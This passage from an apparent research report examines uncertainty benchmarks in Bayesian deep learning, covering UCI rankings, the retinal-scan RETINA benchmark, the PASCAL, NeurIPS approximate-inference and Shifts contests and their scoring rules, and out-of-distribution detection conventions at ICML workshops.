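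Filos and colleagues' main evidence was an earlier ranking from *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Li and colleagues, 2016), which compared 16 methods by log-likelihood on the ten UCI datasets. Mean-field inference had an average rank of 7.50, where 1 is best, and dropout had 12.10. On the retinal benchmark, dropout did better than mean-field inference. Filos and colleagues added that researchers had since published several computationally demanding extensions of mean-field inference and had done less work on dropout and ensembles. They thought the UCI datasets were probably part of the reason, but they cited only a few papers and did not count the papers on each side.

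They were right about scale. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo came second among the neural-network methods in the 2016 ranking, with 8.80. It samples from the posterior accurately but slowly, and a 2021 NeurIPS competition used it as its reference. Tuning it took about three days on a dataset of 46,000 proteins, and Bui and colleagues could not run it on the song dataset at all. Being slow on large datasets hardly lowers a method's ranking on a benchmark made mostly of small ones.

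The reversal between dropout and mean-field inference is much weaker evidence. Mean-field inference's average rank of 7.50 came from a network with two hidden layers, while Bui and colleagues copied the dropout results from an earlier paper that used one layer. With one layer, mean-field inference had an average rank of 9.00. An older version of mean-field inference came last, at 15.10, so the two versions of mean-field inference were further apart in rank than mean-field inference and dropout.

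The results on the song dataset, where the task is to predict the year of release, also look odd. The three copied results have typical errors of 8.85 to 9.03 years, while every method that Bui and colleagues ran themselves has an error of 5.28 years or less. The lowest is 0.04 years, or about two weeks. It seems implausible that any method could date a song that precisely from its sound, so the copied and new results are probably not comparable on this dataset.

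Filos and colleagues also included a table of UCI results, which does not support the claim that UCI favours mean-field inference. Dropout has a better log-likelihood than mean-field inference on seven of the nine datasets, and deep ensembles do on eight. On these figures, the UCI and retinal-scan results mostly agree.

But these figures have problems too. On the power-plant dataset, dropout and mean-field inference have the same typical error, 4.02, yet their log-likelihoods are −2.80 and −7.54. A model that predicts bell curves of constant width $\sigma$ and has a typical error of $r$ gets an average log-likelihood of

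$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With both set to 4.02, this comes to −2.81, almost the same as dropout's score. To score as badly as mean-field inference did, a model would have to predict a typical error of about 1.1. That looks more like a badly set noise level than a basic flaw in the method. Filos and colleagues credit the mean-field numbers to Mukhoti and colleagues, whose tables contain no mean-field results, so it is unclear how anyone tuned the method.

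### How much tuning mattered

Mukhoti and colleagues had already shown that UCI comparisons are easy to get wrong. Some researchers followed the 2015 protocol and trained their networks for 40 passes through the data, while others trained until the network stopped improving. Several papers compared methods trained the second way with results from the 40-pass runs.

To see how much this mattered, Mukhoti and colleagues trained dropout networks for 4,000 passes and tuned the dropout rate and noise level. The typical error fell from 1.66 to 0.54 on the energy-efficiency dataset and from 1.11 to 0.67 on the yacht dataset. Dropout then matched or outperformed most of the newer methods whose papers had claimed better results, and only one of the four they checked stayed clearly ahead. Gal had helped to invent dropout inference and co-wrote both this paper and the retinal one, so he had an interest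 in dropout doing well, but the improvement came from giving it the same training time as the competing methods.

The dropout column in the UCI table of Filos and colleagues is identical to the results of the short, untuned runs. With the tuned results, dropout would beat their mean-field results on eight datasets instead of seven. This suggests that training time and tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. It does not settle which method is better on UCI, because mean-field inference might also have improved if it had been trained and tuned more carefully.

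Even careful comparisons on these datasets can produce different winners. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on 50 random samples of each training size and scored the whole predicted distribution. On the energy data, dropout was almost certainly better than ensembles with 50 training examples, but ensembles were almost certainly better with 200. Ensembles won on the yacht data at 50 and 100 examples, while dropout won on a robot-arm dataset at every size. These training sets are smaller than those in the usual UCI protocol, so the standard rankings may be somewhat more stable.

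The same team found in *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) that a single run can be very misleading. At the worst training size on the robot-arm data, one run of an ordinary network with a learned noise level had only a 14% chance of scoring within 10% of its long-run average.

UCI therefore probably did not favour mean-field inference. Researchers may still have acted on the flawed 2016 ranking. If they did, much of the problem was mismatched baselines, which larger images would not have fixed.

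### The same scans with a larger network

Two years later, a team with some of the same members repeated the retinal comparison on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the RETINA benchmark at a new NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. The team replaced the 2019 network, which they called outdated, with ResNet-50, a standard image network with about ten times as many parameters. They tried more than 400 combinations of settings and trained at least six models per method.

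RETINA has two tests of distribution shift. In the first, models learn from images with at most moderate disease and are then tested on severe cases. Dropout did well on this test: after referring about half of the severe images, it classified the rest with 100% accuracy. In the second, models again learn from the Kaggle images, which came from the United States, and are tested on the Indian ones.

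On the American test images, dropout's lead grew. With half the images referred, its AUROC was 95.3%, against 91.7% for a deep ensemble and 85.5% for mean-field inference, which now did worse than an ordinary network. But on the Indian images, mean-field inference beat dropout by 93.8% to 87.4%, the opposite of the 2019 result. Referring half the images raised mean-field inference's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points and dropout's by only 1.3. When Band and colleagues referred 70% of the images, dropout's AUROC fell to 65.3%, while mean-field inference's was still 93.0%.

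Dropout ranked above the mean-field method in the 2019 results on Indian patients and below it in 2021, even though the country, the disease and the source of the images stayed the same. The larger network is one possible reason, but the team also changed the image processing and the way it trained the mean-field models. Band and colleagues concluded that rankings depend on the task, which weakens the case for treating the retinal ranking as the true one and dismissing UCI's.

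The new benchmark showed that most of the models were poor at choosing which patients to refer, a failure that the usual measure misses. Without referral, nearly every method had a higher AUROC on the Indian images than on the American ones, and almost all met a British standard for retinopathy screening. Someone who looked only at those results might have judged the models safe to use. The UCI datasets have no referral task, so they could not have revealed the failure.

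### What researchers used next

The 2019 team had released its code as *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks*, a package meant to make testing on retinal scans as easy as testing on handwritten digits. The team also planned benchmarks for street scenes, unusual objects on roads and the shapes of galaxies, but all three are still marked "pre-alpha". According to a notice in the repository, it is no longer updated and users should turn to Google's Uncertainty Baselines.

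That successor, described in *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), is a much larger collection that researchers at Google built with several of the Oxford researchers, including Filos and Gal. In October 2021 it covered 19 methods and nine datasets (Nado and Tran, 2021, *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*). Retinopathy was one of the nine, and at that point the only one with fully released tuning results and trained models. The retinal benchmark thus survived as part of a general toolkit. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a code update in April 2025, so people were still maintaining the repository then. It also recorded 1,502 stars (users' bookmarks), but these do not show how many people used the retinal data.

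Researchers kept using the older tests. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) mentions RETINA but reports that the field has no single benchmark and that most papers use MNIST, CIFAR or ImageNet, with UCI also popular. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large comparison of Bayesian methods under distribution shift, cites both retinal papers but takes many of its tasks from WILDS, a separate collection of real-world datasets. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) still called UCI one of the standard tests of uncertainty and used it alongside CIFAR.

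Later method papers follow the same pattern. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) combines UCI datasets with MNIST. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) tests on CIFAR-10 and several of the 2015 datasets, including Boston housing, and one of its networks still has layers of only 50 units. These papers were not randomly sampled, so they show that UCI datasets are still used but not how common their use is.

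There are two good explanations for this. First, RETINA contains more than 80 gigabytes of images, and producing its results took over 100 days of computing on Google's specialised chips, while a 50-unit network can train on the yacht dataset's 308 examples on a laptop. Second, some researchers prefer small datasets. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) concentrates on the five smallest UCI sets because Bayesian methods should matter most when data is scarce. That reason is sensible, though it applies less well to claims about large networks.

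The workshop seems to have had limited influence. Critics of the UCI datasets gave a prominent talk there, one of them was an organiser, and they supplied working code, yet the old datasets were still in use seven years later. Mukhoti and colleagues made a narrower request, for fairer baselines, which may have had more effect. *BALI* (2024) keeps the original UCI protocol, including the single layer of 50 units, and copies the results for four rival methods from those methods' papers, but for dropout it uses the inventors' own code with improved results.

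## Uncertainty competitions: what each scoring rule rewarded

Contest organisers can enforce a benchmark that workshop organisers could only recommend, because entrants must score well on it to win. Contests are therefore a good place to look for benchmarks that changed which methods people used. Three contests on predictive uncertainty, one held in 2004 and 2005 and two at NeurIPS in 2021, used very different scores.

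### The PASCAL challenge and the density loophole

PASCAL, a network of European research groups, held its Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge more than a decade before the safety workshops. The organisers presented it at a meeting in Southampton in April 2005 (VideoLectures, *PASCAL First Challenges Workshop, Southampton 2005*, 2005). They wanted to know whether algorithms could give good probabilities as well as good single guesses. Entrants competed on regression and classification tasks under two kinds of score (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, 2006). Traditional scores evaluated only the single best guess, while new ones evaluated the whole predicted distribution. On the regression tasks, the new scores included NLL, applied to a probability density.

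NLL rewards a model for accurately estimating how large its errors are likely to be, and some entrants worked on that estimate. Cawley, Talbot and Chapelle (2006), in *Estimating Predictive Variances with Kernel Ridge Regression*, started from a method that predicts an outcome from similar training examples, and added an input-dependent estimate of the noise. A model usually fits its training data too closely, so its errors there understate the noise. They corrected for this by predicting each training example from all the others, and tested the approach on all three regression tasks.

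NLL on a density has a loophole, because a density, unlike a probability, can be far larger than 1. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability into a spike one millionth of a unit wide. The density there is 0.01 divided by 0.000001, or 10,000. If the true value falls inside the spike, the model's NLL is −ln 10,000, or about −9.2, where lower is better. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 can never score below 0.92, and averages 1.42 if that standard deviation is correct.

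The spike also raises NLL by only 0.01 on each case it misses, so adding one improves the average score for any exact value that occurs more than about once in a thousand cases. Real data often contain such values because people round their measurements and instruments have upper limits. If 5% of the answers are exactly 20, a spike at 20 improves the average score by about 0.5, as much as cutting the model's typical error by 40%. Making the spike a thousand times narrower gains another 0.35 without increasing the penalty on misses, and a modeller can keep narrowing it indefinitely. Entrants therefore had a reason to look for repeated values, though this does not show that anyone won by doing so.

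The team that won on one of the datasets, Outaouais, criticised NLL afterwards for being "local", meaning that it depends only on the density at the exact true value. A forecast that just misses gets no credit for being close. The team preferred the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

$F(x)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value $y$. The score is small when most of the predicted probability lies close to $y$. For a single-number forecast, the score equals the absolute error.

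CRPS nearly closes the loophole. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the true value, has a CRPS of 0.234. Moving 1% of the probability into a spike on the exact answer improves the score only to 0.229, no matter how narrow the spike is.

CRPS penalizes overconfidence much less than NLL does, though. When the true value is 1, a forecast of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an NLL of 48.6, against 1.4 for a more cautious forecast of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Their CRPS values are much closer, at 0.94 and 0.60. Someone who mainly fears confident mistakes might reasonably keep NLL and find another way to deal with repeated values.

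Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If 5% of the answers are exactly 20, the true distribution has a spike there, and NLL correctly rewards a model that predicts it. But this reward can outweigh everything else a user cares about. The Outaouais winners made the same general point, that a proper score is useful but may not identify the best methods for practical work.

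Their criticism doesn't seem to have changed much in machine learning. Ten years later, researchers adopted log-likelihood as part of the UCI convention, and one of the UCI datasets is used to predict the year a song came out, which is always a whole number. A model that put all its probability into spikes a millionth of a year wide, one at each whole year, would score 13.8 higher than a smooth forecast without being any better at telling when a song came out. Most methods in those comparisons predict smooth curves and can't exploit this, which may be why the problem attracted little attention.

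Scores like CRPS are more common in contests about weather and climate. *EVA 2019 data competition on spatio-temporal prediction* (2019) describes a contest on extreme temperatures in the Red Sea that used a version of CRPS weighted toward the extremes. Meteorologists had proposed scores of this family by 1969, so their use in these contests can't be credited to the PASCAL contest.

Even the way organisers average a score can matter. S2S AI Challenge's *s2s-ai-challenge legacy* (2021) documents a weather contest that used the ranked probability score, the counterpart of CRPS for ordered categories such as cold, normal and warm. The organisers measured each entry's relative improvement over a forecast based on long-run frequencies, so a result above zero meant the entry had beaten that forecast. At first they computed the improvement for each case, then averaged the results. Nine days before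 the deadline, after complaints, they switched to averaging the raw scores before computing the improvement, and rescored every earlier submission.

Suppose the reference forecast scores 0.50 and 0.02 on two cases, and an entry scores 0.25 and 0.06, where lower is better. The old formula gives the entry −0.75, much worse than the reference, because it divides by the reference's score of only 0.02 on the second case. The new formula gives it +0.40. Under the old rule, an entrant would have benefited from concentrating on cases that were already easy.

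### The 2021 contest on approximate inference

In the second contest, the organisers scored each entry by how closely its predictions matched those of an almost exact Bayesian neural network, rather than the truth.

A method can score well on an ordinary benchmark's test data without accurately approximating the Bayesian posterior. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten inference methods and found that common measures, including log-likelihood on test data, can be misleading.

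The reference came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow but accurate sampler that came second among neural-network methods in the 2016 UCI ranking. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose shape depends on the posterior. If it runs long enough, the places the particle visits are a fair sample of plausible network weights. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on 512 of Google's specialised chips for *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). For one network on CIFAR-10, they collected 720 samples, which took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. That is too much for a product, but the contest organisers needed a reference for only a few datasets.

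For classification, they compared an entrant's probabilities $p$ with the reference probabilities $\hat p$ in two ways:

$$\text{Agreement}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j \hat p_{ij}=\arg\max_j p_{ij}\Big]$$

$$\text{Total variation}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_j\big|\hat p_{ij}-p_{ij}\big|$$

Agreement is the share of test images for which the entrant and the reference give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation is the average amount of probability the entrant would have to move between classes to match the reference. If the reference gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and an entrant gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they agree on the class and the total variation is 0.1. If the photograph actually shows a dog, both predictions are wrong, but the entrant's score stays the same. For regression, the organisers used the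 Wasserstein-2 distance, which is roughly how far the predicted probability would have to move to match the reference distribution.

The contest's website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), describes two tracks. The extended track used retinal scans, CIFAR-10, a set of small medical images called MedMNIST, and UCI regression data with gaps in the training examples. The organisers planned to use only retinal scans in the light track but switched to CIFAR-10 for the final ranking. Entrants had to use a prescribed network for each dataset, so they could improve their scores only by approximating that network's posterior better.

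The contest drew hundreds of submissions. These are the scores of the top three, as *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), a later paper on the winning method, gives them:

| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | UCI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON (1st) | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.094 |
| Multi-SWAG (2nd) | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.166 |
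| Sequential anchored ensembles (3rd) | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 → 0.116 |

In the last row, 0.116 is the UCI distance and 0.107 is the entry's total variation on MedMNIST. The winner's lead was small, and Multi-SWAG agreed with the reference on MedMNIST slightly more often than the winner did.

All three entries combined several separately found solutions. A network's posterior usually has many "modes", distinct groups of weight settings that fit the data well. Mean-field inference fits bell curves around one mode. Multi-IVON trains several networks from scratch, learns a bell curve for every weight in each, and averages their predictions. Multi-SWAG does much the same but fits the curves differently. The third entry is a variant of the deep ensemble. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' report, concludes that covering several modes matters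 a great deal and that researchers should stop treating deep ensembles as a "non-Bayesian" alternative.

### Whether fidelity makes a model safer

The organisers argued for their score on the grounds that accuracy on one task measures only performance on that task, while correct inference should make a model more reliable in many settings. Izmailov and colleagues had already published tests of their methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on copies with blur, noise and other corruptions. Their results supported the organisers' argument on the ordinary images but counted against it on the corrupted ones.

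| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with reference, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 | 86.0 (between its own runs) |
| Cyclical sampler | 89.6 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| Preconditioned cyclical sampler | 87.5 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Momentum sampler | 89.4 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Basic sampler | 89.3 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
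| Mean-field inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

The four samplers are related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but use small batches of data and need less computation. On corrupted images, the basic sampler was the most accurate method but ranked fifth of seven for agreement with the reference, which was itself no more accurate than a single ordinary network. A contest that scored entrants on agreement with the reference would therefore have penalised them for being more accurate than it.

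A posterior is correct only relative to the training data and the modeller's assumptions, so even an exact posterior can predict poorly on blurred images. If the training images contain no blur, they provide little information about which weights will work well on blurred ones. Izmailov and colleagues also found that they could make the predictions more robust by sharpening the posterior, which moves it away from the exact answer.

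Fidelity is still useful. On ordinary images, the reference had better accuracy and log-likelihood than every alternative in the main comparison. It was also slightly better than a deep ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 from other image sets, with AUROCs of 0.857 against 0.853 on one set and 0.881 against 0.853 on another, though a specialised detector reached 0.882 and 0.991. A reference also helps researchers diagnose failures, which is different from scoring safety. If an approximation that needs less compute fails where the near-exact posterior succeeds, the problem is in the approximation. If both fail, better inference won't help, and the modeller has to change the assumptions or the data.

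The reference is also imperfect, because nobody can prove that such a sampler has explored the whole posterior, and its separate runs agreed on only 94% of ordinary images.

### The Shifts Challenge and the error-retention curve

The organisers of the Shifts Challenge, also at NeurIPS in 2021, went back to grading predictions against the truth. Yandex, the Russian internet company, ran it with groups at Oxford and Cambridge. The researchers, who again included Yarin Gal, a co-author of the retinal benchmark, made a similar complaint that most work on uncertainty used small images or small tables. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) offered data from working services instead.

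In the first of three tracks, entrants predicted air temperature from 123 weather measurements and forecasts. The training data covered tropical, dry and mild climates from September to early April, while the shifted part of the final test came from snowy and polar regions between May and July. In the second track, entrants translated text that included slang, profanity and emojis. In the third, they used data from self-driving cars to predict where nearby vehicles would go, with shifts in location, season and weather.

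Malinin and colleagues objected to the usual practice of measuring robustness and uncertainty separately. They doubted that a model should always flag shifted inputs, since it may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and may fail on rare examples of a familiar kind. Users need to know whether a particular prediction is likely to be wrong.

Their score, the area under the error-retention curve, imitates a system that can hand difficult cases to a person:

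1. Sort the predictions from most to least uncertain.
2. Replace the most uncertain prediction with the correct answer, as if an expert had supplied it, and recompute the average error over the whole dataset.
3. Repeat until no predictions by the model remain.
4. Plot the average error against the share of predictions retained, and measure the area under the curve. Lower is better.

A model that misses four temperatures by 3, 2, 1 and 0 degrees has squared errors of 9, 4, 1 and 0, which average 3.5. If its uncertainty ranks the four cases perfectly, replacing its predictions with the true temperatures, most uncertain first, lowers the average to 1.25, then 0.25, then 0. Plotting the average against the fraction replaced and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.81 under the curve. If the ranking is random, the expected area is half the starting error, or 1.75. If the ranking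 is reversed, the area is 2.69.

An entrant can therefore lower the area by making better predictions or by better identifying which ones are bad, and the score does not show which. A second model with an average squared error of 1.4 and random uncertainty estimates would have an expected area of 0.70, and would beat the first model despite that model's perfect ranking. Users may want this, since fewer mistakes are good, but it means a team could win an uncertainty contest by improving accuracy alone.

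The area also gives equal weight to every rate of referral, from none to all. A self-driving car that handed control to a person half the time would be useless, so its designers care mostly about the part of the curve where the model handles nearly every case itself. Malinin and colleagues partly addressed this by also reporting a score for the 95% of cases with the lowest uncertainty. The curve is also calculated as if the expert were always right, which is optimistic for translation and even more so for a fast-moving car.

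The contest's organisers invited short papers proposing additional scores and offered to put the papers forward for review at the Bayesian Deep Learning workshop. They planned to decide on any additions the day before the final phase began. This gave workshop participants a formal way to influence a benchmark, which is rare among the cases in this report.

Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge* (2021) lists Ivan Bondarenko as the winner on weather and Alexei Postnikov on vehicle motion, each with a $5,000 prize. Nobody won the translation track, because no entry beat the organisers' benchmark.

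That benchmark was an ensemble, as were the organisers' baselines on the other tracks. On the weather track, Malinin and colleagues averaged ten models built from decision trees. Compared with a single model, this reduced the typical error from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees on familiar data and from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees on shifted data. The reduction was nearly three times as large on shifted data, but the ensemble's error there was still 0.85 degrees higher than on familiar data, compared with a gap of 1.00 degree for the single model.

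A year later, *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis and data on the power consumption of cargo ships. The team used the same retention score but had to adjust the error measure it was based on. The usual measure for scans, the Dice coefficient, rises with the overlap between the damaged areas marked by a model and those marked by experts. It also tends to be higher for patients with more damage, so a model could look better simply because it was tested on sicker people. The team normalised the coefficient to remove this effect.

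On scans from a hospital outside the training set, performance fell by more than ten percentage points. Transformer-based networks scored about two points higher than the standard design, but their performance fell about as much on the outside scans. Dropout, which had done well on retinal scans in 2019, severely reduced the accuracy of the standard network, so the retinal results were a poor guide to choosing a method here.

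### What spread after the contests

Of the winning methods, IVON has the best-documented later use. It learns a mean and a variance for each weight during training and uses the variance to adjust how far each weight moves, so it can replace the standard training algorithm. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* reports that IVON's developers trained versions of GPT-2, an early large language model, with up to 773 million weights. The largest version had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with the standard algorithm. The developers had dropped a correction term that the contest version needed, which made the method easier to tune.

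This reuse is in research code, mostly by the people who invented the method, and the contest is unlikely to have been its main cause. Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, a member of the winning team, had been publishing on closely related algorithms since 2018. The later paper discusses the contest in one paragraph of its main text and a short appendix section. It argues for IVON mainly on accuracy, computing requirements and calibration, none of which the contest scored.

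Deep ensembles already had a good reputation, and the contests strengthened it. Malinin and colleagues described model averaging as the de facto standard for estimating uncertainty before anyone had entered their contest. They chose ensembles as baselines partly because these improve both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, and partly for convenience, since ensembles need little adaptation to a new task and work without advance knowledge of the shift. The 2021 inference contest gave researchers a better argument for calling ensembles Bayesian, a view that Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov, who helped to run the contest, had defended in 2020. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* later also described ensembles as a rough approximation to the posterior, and noted that people had first seen them as a rival to Bayesian methods.

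The contests probably confirmed deep ensembles more than they changed what people used. The two 2021 contests used almost unrelated scores, and averaging several models did well under both. If the choice of score had been decisive, the winners would probably have differed more. Still, a method that covered a single mode could have won the inference contest, though none did.

Averaging several models' predictions is still the standard advice. At a summer school in August 2026, the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026) told students that deep ensembles are usually the strongest simple way to improve all four of the contest's scores at once. The scores are NLL, the Brier score, a separate measure of calibration, and an AUROC for whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. The contest ranks teams on each score separately and adds up points for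 the ranks, so that nobody can win by exploiting a single score. The guidance also warns that temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number, can greatly improve the first three scores while barely moving the AUROC. A team has to change which predictions the model is unsure about to improve the AUROC.

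## Out-of-distribution detection at the ICML workshops

Researchers working on OOD detection already shared a test when the first of ICML's workshops on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning met in June 2019. They trained a classifier on one set of images and measured how well it could tell those images from images in a different set. The workshops' organisers never prescribed a dataset or a score, as the contest organisers had, but several of them had helped to create this convention. Later experiments suggest that the test favoured detectors that respond to changes in how pictures look, which are often not the changes a user wants to detect.

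### The maximum-softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) started the convention with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They listed the choice of standard tasks and scores among the paper's contributions and hoped that other researchers would adopt them.

Their detector is the simple one from the example of digits and cats, which flags an input when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. It works with any ordinary classifier. The last layer of such a network produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

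$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An image with logits of 5, 2 and 1 has a top probability of 0.94. One with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 has a top probability of 0.51, so it looks less familiar. But softmax uses exponentials, which grow quickly, so adding 2 to the second image's largest logit raises its top probability to 0.88. Softmax probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how confident a network should be. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. The top probability still separated digits from noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

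They tried it on images, text and speech. These are some of the results:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96 |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters (notMNIST) | 85 |
| MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 91 |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95 |
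| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75 |
| Wall Street Journal | Twitter | 80 |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 61 |

In the newsgroup test, unlike the image tests, the familiar and unfamiliar examples came from the same source. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on 15 of the collection's 20 subjects and treated the other five as unfamiliar. The detector did much worse on this test than on most of the image pairs, though it did well on a similar test with Reuters stories. Image researchers mostly copied the pairs of different datasets. They later added others, including SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, which was often paired with CIFAR-10.

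Besides AUROC, many later papers report the false-positive rate at 95% recall. The researcher loosens the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then measures the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. If the detector flags 95 of 100 unfamiliar cat images and 200 of 1,000 familiar digits at that threshold, the rate is 20%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still do badly on this score. Suppose it ranks 90% of the cats as stranger than every digit, and the other 10% as less strange than any digit. Its AUROC is 90%, which is "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. But to catch 95% of the cats, it has to flag every digit, so its false-positive rate is 100%.

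Some researchers instead define the rate with familiar inputs as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the digits, then measure the share of cats it also accepts, which is only 10% for the same detector. Swapping the positives and negatives doesn't change AUROC, but it can change this rate a lot, so figures from papers that define it differently aren't comparable.

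### The organisers and their calls

Five people organised the first workshop, in Long Beach on 14 June 2019: Yixuan Li of Facebook, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, Justin Gilmer of Google Brain, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley. All but Gilmer also helped organise the 2020 and 2021 workshops.

Three of them had written papers that shaped the benchmark, including the baseline paper. In 2018, Li and two colleagues proposed a detector called ODIN and added more image pairs. In 2019, Hendrycks, Dietterich and another colleague showed that detectors improve when they train on examples of known outliers. All of these papers appeared at ICLR, another main AI conference, before the workshop existed, so the workshop can't have created the convention, although it did gather many of the people who used it.

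The calls for papers in all three years used the example of digits and cats, which come from very different datasets and are easy to tell apart. The 2016 baseline had already scored 95% at distinguishing pictures in CIFAR-10, which includes cats, from digits.

The organisers became more interested in benchmarks between 2019 and 2021. The ICML (2019) call listed four areas of work and did not mention benchmark datasets. A year later, *Call for Papers* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) included datasets and protocols for testing under distribution shift as one of five areas and invited authors to submit new ones. By 2021 the organisers were calling such work critical. None of the calls specified which dataset to use.

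Workshop paper titles rarely name datasets, so they don't show how many papers paired CIFAR with SVHN. ICML's *Poster Session* lists 140 posters for 2020. One has CIFAR in its title and none has SVHN. Neither name appears in the 108 titles in the 2021 list, *Accepted Papers*. Talk summaries are slightly more informative. In the ICML (2019) programme, a talk on sparse networks used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and speech recordings, and Terrance Boult's keynote began with MNIST and CIFAR before moving to face recognition.

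The titles show growing interest in the task. In 2020, 11 of the 140 titles (8%) mentioned detecting out-of-distribution inputs, anomalies, outliers or novelty. In 2021, 22 of the 108 did (20%). Some of these papers offered alternatives to the usual dataset pairs, such as a benchmark of medical images in 2020 and a cybersecurity dataset in 2021. Others were critical, including the 2021 paper "No True State-of-the-Art? OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets" by Fahim Tajwar and three colleagues.

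### Whether the pairs tested anything useful

In 2019, the year of the first workshop, Ahmed and Courville's *Detecting semantic anomalies* described the image pairs as rapidly becoming the standard benchmark and argued that they had little practical relevance.

They mainly argued that datasets differ in many ways that users don't care about. Someone who uses a program to recognise objects wants it to keep working with a new camera or heavier image compression, and to raise an alarm only for a new kind of object. A detector that tells CIFAR-10 from another dataset may be responding to new kinds of object or to differences like camera and compression. What counts as an anomaly also depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous if the task is to classify scenes, but a program that recognises beds should still recognise the bed. Some of the dataset pairs were also badly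 chosen. TinyImageNet, often used as the unfamiliar dataset for CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also in CIFAR-10.

To show how little the pairs demanded, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that knows nothing about objects. It models how often each pixel brightness occurs in each colour channel of CIFAR-10, using a mixture of three bell curves, and flags images whose pixels are improbable. They scored it by average precision:

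$$\text{AP}=\sum_k P_k\,(R_k-R_{k-1})$$

At the $k$-th threshold, $P_k$ is the precision (the share of flagged images that are anomalous) and $R_k$ is the recall (the share of anomalies that are flagged). The pixel detector scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of the five unfamiliar datasets in the ODIN paper, which compares well with much more sophisticated methods. It scored 58.1% on the fifth, which consists of small, often nearly uniform patches cropped from scene photographs. Measuring how many edges each image contained scored about 87.5% on that dataset.

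Ahmed and Courville preferred average precision because anomalies are usually rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, a detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 95 of them but raises 495 false alarms. Only 16% of its alarms are real, although both rates look good.

They proposed to hold out classes from a single dataset, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done with newsgroups. For CIFAR-10, this meant training ten sets of classifiers, each without one of the ten classes, and testing whether they flagged the missing class. The pixel detector's average precision dropped to 11.2%, barely above the 10% that random guessing would get.

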